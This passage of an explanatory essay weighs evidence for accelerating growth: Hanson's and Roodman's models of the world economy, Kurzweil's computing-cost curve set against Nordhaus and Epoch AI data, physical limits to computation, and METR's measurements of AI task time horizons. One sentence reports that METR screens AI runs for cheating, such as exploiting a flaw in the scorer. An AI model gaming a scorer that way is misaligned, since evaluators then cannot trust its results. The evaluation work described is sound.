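| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | not comparable |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 480-fold |
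| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 145-fold | over 590-fold |

Hanson estimated that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next growth mode sped up growth by a factor similar to earlier ones. He thought such a mode might begin in the twenty-first century, if faster growth is possible. He calculated sample start dates by assuming that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount. Two of these, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and others ranged from 2067 to 2120.

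The estimate's apparent precision is unjustified, because it rests on three ratios and only two of them compare one economy with another. The third compares early human output with the record of brain size among animals, and Hanson says that brain size does not translate directly into output. That leaves two transitions between economies, which are too few to show how much the next one might differ.

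The industrial mode is uncertain as well. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 percent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. World product took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's model treats the present as the middle of a slow transition, in which growth has not yet reached its full rate.

Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four exponentials together. It needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which has no obvious interpretation, but it did better than his preferred model in his test. Using data only up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. For the next mode, the simpler model gives doubling times from 18 days to 4 years.

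His published estimates shifted in a similar way. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of another version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says that the record "weakly suggests" a figure in days. The record does seem to be weak evidence for that speed, and even for another mode coming at all.

### Roodman's random histories

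Kremer and Hanson both fitted smooth curves and treated the deviations as noise around them. But a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows, because growth builds on whatever level it has reached. Roodman therefore made chance part of the growth process. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world product, s measures how productively people reinvest it, and δ allows for losses such as decay. B is the feedback exponent, called e earlier. Each shock alters Y and so changes the odds of everything afterwards. One simulated history can reach industry a thousand years before another that started from the same point.

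In Roodman's preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BC, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found a similar value. In that paper, world output from AD 1 to 1973 was inversely proportional to the square of the time left before it would become infinite, which is equivalent to B = 0.5. The median year in which output becomes infinite in Roodman's model is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data gave medians of 2041 and 2060. For population alone, the median was 2175.

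To account for uncertainty, Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones and varied both the fitted parameters and the shocks in his simulations. When he raised or lowered all past output in line with the historical error margins, the median year moved only to 2043 or 2050.

Recent data affect the end date much more. When he ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, because growth in those years was too slow. A smooth curve with B = 0.55 and an end date of 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000.

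Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, but that figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. His own checks suggest the model is wrong. Output was increasingly high relative to the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and increasingly low from 1960 onwards. The model assumes independent shocks, which should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction. When he extended the data back a million years, the model gave a 98 percent chance that early humans would never reach economic takeoff.

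Roodman interprets the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, since that would break the laws of physics. In his equations, steady growth almost never occurs if all the inputs to production depend on output. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that something outside the model grows at a fixed rate. The instability can also make output fall. In one simulation where production used up natural resources, output rose steeply and then collapsed to zero.

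### One hyperbola or a few jumps

The strongest challenge to these curves is that the data behind them are weak. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well.

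Paul Christiano replied that growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. However, he accepted that this argument depends on the population of AD 1, which is very uncertain. If historians have underestimated it so badly that population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible. Roodman's sources allow for an error of that size, so the evidence for acceleration before 1500 is weak.

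In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reported an estimate of the feedback exponent based on population figures up to 1700. The plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means exponential growth, but the range also includes values that would eventually produce a singularity, so the older data are consistent with both.

Christiano's better argument uses the more reliable data from after 1500. Three separate exponentials fit this period badly because growth accelerated more or less continuously. A model with more adjustable numbers also needs to fit better to be equally believable. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the early rise in population. Their arrival was a single event, and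 no growth law predicts another like it.

Fossil fuels are a less convincing cause of the early acceleration. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and the mass use of these fuels, partly because carbon dioxide levels rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But as Garfinkel noted, coal mattered little to world growth before the nineteenth century.

Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1), when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Episodic acceleration could also lead to one, since the waiting times between Hanson's growth modes would shrink towards zero if new modes kept coming and each was a hundred times faster than the last.

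Newer work on productivity supports the idea of a few separate accelerations. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it instead rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) confirmed the additive pattern across countries and periods, and showed that professional forecasts follow it too.

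On this evidence, productivity grows linearly between the steps (the case e = −1). The acceleration came from the steps themselves, and three in four centuries are too few to predict a fourth. Living standards can still rise faster than productivity, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. For example, American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, which is close to exponential growth with a doubling time of 41 years.

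## Computing power per dollar and its physical limits

The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled every one to three years for most of the time since the Second World War, while American output per person takes decades to double. Of the curves that people cite as evidence for a general law of acceleration, this one has the best data, because manufacturers publish the speeds and prices of their machines, and calculations per second are a clearer unit than milestones or bits of functional information.

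### Kurzweil's 49 machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers. The machines cover five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet moves), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic axis because the doubling time shortened. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000.

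Kurzweil fitted these data with a double exponential, where y is the year:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023. Kurzweil expected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain.

That forecast failed. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* (2023), a post that defends Kurzweil's curve, lists Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for $30,603. That is the chip's highest advertised speed, for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. It works out to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, about 1/150 of what Kurzweil expected. If computing power per dollar now doubles every 1.7 years, his forecast will have been about 12 years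 too early. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia had that peak speed in 2012.

Kurzweil's newer figures also fall short of the formula. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, while the formula gives a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023. Growth by a factor of 11,200 in 18 years is 13.5 doublings, or one every 1.3 years, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. He describes the trend in the book's chart, from 1939 to 2023, as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which supports ordinary exponential growth rather than the double exponential of 2001.

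### Two centuries of computing

The economist William Nordhaus built a longer and larger series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using prices and speeds for 253 devices. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, meaning roughly someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion.

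Almost all of that fall came after 1944, when Nordhaus estimates the trend broke sharply. The best machines before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the cost of computing fell so slowly that the trend in his regression is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950 probably averages several decades of slow progress with the jump when electronic computers arrived at the end.

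Nordhaus used the speed of addition up to about 1944 and more complicated tests afterwards, but this change of measure does not seem to explain the break. He also measured the addition speed of later machines, up to 1978, and the two measures grew at nearly the same rate.

The pace did not rise steadily after the break either. Nordhaus found that progress slowed in the 1970s but could not explain why. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes a separate analysis by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also found a slowdown, in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by a recovery.

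### Whether the growth is faster than exponential

The most careful statistical test supports Kurzweil up to a point. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed data storage, transmission and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of these six series go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers counted only machines that set a new record, and fitted a family of curves that includes slower-than-exponential, exponential and hyperbolic growth. This amounts to estimating e in the feedback equation dW/dt = k · W^(1+e). The estimate was above zero for all six series, by more than chance would explain, so doubling times had shrunk.

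The hyperbola, a double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break all fitted the data well, and the differences were too small to choose between them. A single break like the one Nordhaus found could therefore account for the shrinking doubling times, without any law that keeps shortening them. The singularity dates of the hyperbolas were too uncertain to be useful. The data come from a compilation published in 2006, so they can't show whether doubling times kept shrinking after that.

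The best figures since then are for graphics chips, or GPUs, which most AI systems now run on. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 models released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For the models that AI researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years. For AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI finds that it grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

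The table compares these measurements with Kurzweil's 2001 formula, evaluated at the midpoint of each period. The doubling times in the first six rows follow from the yearly rates in Nordhaus's regression.

| Period | Series | Measured doubling time, years | Kurzweil's formula, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 1.9 | 1.7 |
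| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2021, GPUs | Epoch AI | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025, AI chips | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The series cover different machines and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. But the doubling time was about as long in 2023–2025 as in the decades after the Second World War, whereas the law of accelerating returns requires it to keep shrinking.

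*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price-performance* argues that studies of a few recent years capture only one technology, perhaps as its S-curve flattens, and that the next technology will restore the long trend. Nordhaus's figures give this some support, since the slowest decade after the war came just before the fastest. The post's estimate of the current doubling time, 0.93 years, implies a nearly eightfold gain between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold gain, even though its data include the custom AI chips that one would expect to restore the trend.

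The post also adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and describes it as on trend. The card delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what the 2001 formula gives for that year. An error of that size is easy to miss on a chart that covers more than twenty powers of ten.

Progress in AI chips has also been uneven. Speed per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The doubling time is therefore about 12 years or about one year, depending on which period is measured. Epoch AI's figures use advertised peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. They also make Google's and Amazon's in-house chips look better by comparison, because the prices used for those chips are closer to the cost of manufacture.

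Prices can also rise, as they did in 2026 when demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before most of this increase. Kurzweil expects spending on computing to speed up its improvement. That may be right over decades, but factories take years to build, and in the meantime extra spending can make computing more expensive.

### Whether a new technology always takes over

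Kurzweil's chart shows four successful transitions among five technologies. Among the machines Nordhaus studied, relays first appear in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. New technologies arrived quickly during those three decades, but before that, mechanical calculators had barely improved for most of a century, and nothing better had replaced them. No new kind of switch has displaced the silicon transistor since 1971, although Kurzweil's argument requires new technologies to arrive at equal or shrinking intervals.

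In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. None of these has replaced the silicon chip for general use. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), a venture investor's extension of the chart, instead describes a shift from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips designed only for neural networks. These design changes brought large gains, but all three kinds of chip use silicon transistors, while the earlier shifts replaced the switch itself. If either kind of change counts as a "new technology", a forecaster can nearly always find a successor.

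Charts of the fastest machines also leave out technologies that failed. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* mentions thousands of unplotted points below the frontier, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years.

Outside computing, successor technologies often fail to appear. Airliners cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s, and Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a replacement. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) examined small arms over ten centuries, from arrows and crossbow bolts to bullets. The technology changed several times, but projectile energy followed neither an exponential trend nor a faster one. The study found a faster-than-exponential trend in another measure, which combines several features of the weapons. However, the researchers derived that measure's formula from the same historical data while looking for a regular trend,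 so its regularity is weak evidence of a law.

Batteries are a more debatable example. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes the book *The Second Machine Age*, which says that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical rather than digital devices. The price of lithium-ion batteries has since fallen steeply, so the claim holds better for the energy they store per kilogram than for their cost.

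Total production, rather than time, may drive such improvements. According to Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that Wright's law and Moore's law fitted past data equally well in a comparison of many technologies. The two are hard to tell apart because total production has often grown exponentially. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every two years. The forecasts differ once production slows, because under Wright's law the improvement slows too.

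### More researchers for the same pace

Even the steady doubling of chip density under Moore's law has required rapidly growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found rising effort and falling productivity per researcher in other industries.

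This gives a rough estimate of the feedback exponent e for chips. Let W be chip density and S the number of researchers, and suppose that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Then

growth rate of W = k · S · W^e

Density doubled about 25 times while S rose 18-fold, and the growth rate stayed roughly constant. So W^e must have fallen to 1/18 of its earlier value, which gives

e = −log₂ 18 / 25 ≈ −0.17

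With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 12 percent longer than the one before. After 25 doublings, a step that once took two years would take 36 years. The researchers had ever better computers and design software, so the estimate already includes the help that Kurzweil's argument relies on. Improvements in chip design became harder to find, and better tools didn't fully make up for the difficulty. Companies kept the pace steady by hiring, but they can't keep multiplying their research staff by 18 every half-century.

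In the Equitable Growth note *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong objects to saying that doubling chip density has become "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. DeLong thinks it unsurprising that such a step takes about 25 times as many researchers (the figure he quotes), and sees no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. His point about the wording is fair, but the law of accelerating returns is a claim about doubling times, and the extra researchers matter to those however much density each doubling adds.

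Manufacturing costs have also risen. Nagy and colleagues quote an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. At that rate, it would rise about a thousandfold in 30 years. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes the effort behind further miniaturisation as "increasingly heroic".

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

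E = k_B · T · ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The reason is that erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of motion never merge two states completely, so the difference must survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. At 20 °C, which is 293 kelvins, the minimum is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

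An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second it uses about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. This is about 60 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which would leave room for 26 doublings of efficiency if each operation erased only one bit. An 8-bit multiplication in ordinary circuits probably erases a few hundred, which leaves about 18 doublings. If each took two years, they would last until the 2060s. The practical limit is closer, because heat causes frequent errors in circuits that operate near the minimum.

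Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that, as Charles Bennett showed in 1973, a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and in principle need not release any heat. Reversible computing could save energy, but it needs extra steps, which take time, and extra memory.

### How fast a kilogram of matter can compute

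Lloyd's own limit is on how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. By E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change this total, since each processor's maximum speed is proportional to its share of the energy.

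No known technique could build such a machine. All its mass would have to become energy, so it would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Correcting its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers the limits by a factor of a thousand for parallel calculations and a billion for serial ones. Lloyd estimates that ordinary solid matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

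That lower figure, 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram, is the better target for counting doublings. An H100 weighs very roughly a kilogram and performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so reaching the limit would take a 2.5 × 10²⁴-fold increase, or 81 doublings. The number falls to about 73 if each 8-bit operation counts as a few hundred elementary ones. If speed per kilogram doubled every 1.7 years, as speed per dollar has in recent years, the limit would be 125 to 140 years away.

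If it instead followed the shrinking doubling times in Kurzweil's 2001 formula, it would reach the limit in the 2070s. After that, more computing would require more matter. Kurzweil expected physical limits to become important only after this century, which is easier to reconcile with a fixed doubling time than with his own formula.

### A limit for the whole universe

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman ask how much computing any civilisation could ever do. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually move beyond reach, so a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy even in an infinite time. They estimate this limit at about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, collected by self-copying machines that spread at nearly the speed of light and beam the energy home.

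The same expansion keeps space about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins above absolute zero, and cooling a computer below that temperature would take energy. Dividing the available energy by the minimum needed per bit at this temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most that anyone could ever process. Since 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, reaching this limit from a single bit would take 399 doublings, or about 600 years at 18 months each. Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't last longer than that for any civilisation.

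These limits rule out endless exponential growth but barely constrain growth over the next twenty years. Markov points out that engineers have got around apparent limits before, but he also warns that the difficulties of new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet.

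## Measured growth in the abilities of AI systems

Cheaper computing makes better AI systems possible, but it is not a measure of how much they have improved. Researchers measure that by giving the systems problems and recording which ones they solve. The results cover only about seven years, during which leading systems went from answering questions that take a person a few seconds to completing programming jobs that take an expert a working day. The shape of this growth curve depends partly on the scoring method.

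### Why test scores follow S-curves

Most tests report the percentage of correct answers, which can't exceed 100, so the scores of steadily improving systems must level off, whatever happens to their ability. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose quickly toward that limit. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

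Suppose the odds of success (the chance of solving a puzzle divided by the chance of failing) grow by the same factor every month, and the score rises from 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months. The other values in this table are hypothetical.

| Months since launch | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 36 | 550 |
| Score, percent | 1 | 13 | 70 | 97 | 99.8 |

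The odds grow exponentially throughout, about 15-fold every four months. Yet the score rises by 57 points between months 4 and 8 and by fewer than 3 between months 12 and 16. Anyone who looked only at the score would think that progress had sped up sharply and then stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test the system could have passed.

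### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids this ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a system can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 2026 version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR has no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those, as Drew Nguyen and William Fithian note in their reanalysis of METR's data.

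Each AI system then attempts every task about six times, with tools that let it write and run programs. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scorer, and fits a curve to the rest. If t is the length of a task and h is the system's time horizon, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 percent. In METR's original figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. It reached 80 percent success at about 15 minutes, which makes b almost exactly 1. With b equal to 1 and a horizon of one hour, a system succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 33 percent of two-hour tasks and 11 percent of eight-hour tasks.

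Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the result.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

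### How quickly the horizon has doubled

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and recalculated the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported in 2025:

| Models included | Doubling time with the original 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

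(The upper right figure uses old estimates for models from before 2023.) Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

Horizon estimates for the newest models are especially uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours, so the interval runs from no improvement to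 a twelvefold one.

The growth rate is much more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate stays the same if an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount, but it would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error with the public data.

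### Tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on work that needs judgment. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

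These abilities have improved too. METR rated the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the report that none was useful, unless a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. Either way, one can't calculate a doubling time from three or four grades of quality. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

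Companies train AI systems by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check automatically. This training helps most in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tested models without outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before the change.

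The pace of growth varies widely across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen grew about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but a single "growth rate of AI" would average over fields whose rates differ tenfold.

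### Exponential growth in what

METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted the growth of AI systems' time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Those horizons are measured in minutes of expert work, and ability itself might grow differently.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis estimates the difficulty of each task from the AI results, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and gives each system an ability score on the same scale. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in minutes and roughly linear when measured in ability scores. A measure with equal steps, like a thermometer's, would decide between the two descriptions, but as the post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, no measure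 of AI has them.

The horizon at least has a practical meaning, since it concerns how much human labour a system could replace. It is reasonable to ask whether that quantity keeps growing exponentially, even if the answer doesn't settle how intelligence grows.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

There are good reasons to expect the horizon to outgrow any exponential eventually. Suppose a task has many steps and a single error ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it has an even chance of completing 693. A system that notices and repairs its own errors could keep going indefinitely, so its horizon would be infinite. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect a system that can plan tasks lasting several weeks could also handle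 tasks lasting several months.

The horizon would become infinite once AI systems could match experts on tasks of every length. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would require only finite ability. A hyperbola could therefore be literally correct for the horizon, which it can't be for population or economic output, and the date when the curve reaches infinity need not be the date of a technological singularity.

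The shorter doubling times since 2023 seem to support this view, but a single jump in the growth rate could also explain them. Reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024, and horizons have grown faster since about then. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in computing hardware, where a single break in the trend fitted the data as well as a steadily shrinking doubling time.

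A rough calculation shows how little the data reveal about a singularity date. Take three systems: GPT-2 from February 2019, GPT-4 from March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 with 320 minutes. One of the main authors of the original paper wrote, in a note on its limits that METR (2026) published, that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. For the exponential, that is right. For a hyperbola through the three points, it makes an enormous difference:

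| GPT-2's horizon | Feedback exponent e | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.11 | 2030 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.02 | 2049 |

A more thorough analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion. It fitted four curves to the results of individual tasks: an exponential, two that can grow faster, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. A fifth model, which included a singularity date, was uninformative because the data hardly changed the range of dates the analyst had assumed. A METR researcher replied that over the whole period since 2019, the best fits would probably be an exponential and a curve that grows slightly faster.

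### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fit an S-curve whose steepest point has already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put that point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison favours the curve from Ge and colleagues, who minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. A two-minute error barely matters for a model with a two-hour horizon, but for GPT-2 it would be an error of at least fortyfold. Fitting in minutes therefore lets the last few models determine the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

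Their simple curve also implied a ceiling of around 200 minutes. A logistic curve is halfway up at its steepest point, and theirs was steepest in mid-2025, when leading models had horizons of about 100 minutes. The larger task set raised estimates for recent models by up to 55 percent, which would lift the ceiling to a little over five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at 12 hours. The interval was wide, but its lower end was 5.3 hours, just above the higher ceiling.

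Ge and colleagues give more weight to a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first curve was steepest in November 2024 and that the second would be steepest in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. The continued gains in METR's November update are evidence against this model, though the saturation of the older tasks makes a precise test difficult.

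The mathematics behind this model resembles Kurzweil's account of paradigms. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows at k times the rate of one factor before the first midpoint. Each time a factor levels off, the total growth rate falls by the rate of one factor. With five factors, it falls roughly from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then zero. Progress from a fixed set of overlapping technologies therefore slows long before the last one is exhausted. To keep the rate constant, somebody must add a new factor each time an old one levels off.

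Ge and colleagues state that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and do not claim to have refuted the exponential. The outcome depends mainly on whether a breakthrough as useful as reasoning arrives in time, which can't be predicted from a curve fitted to past models.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

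If AI systems help build their successors, growth in their abilities should accelerate, as Good argued in 1965. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

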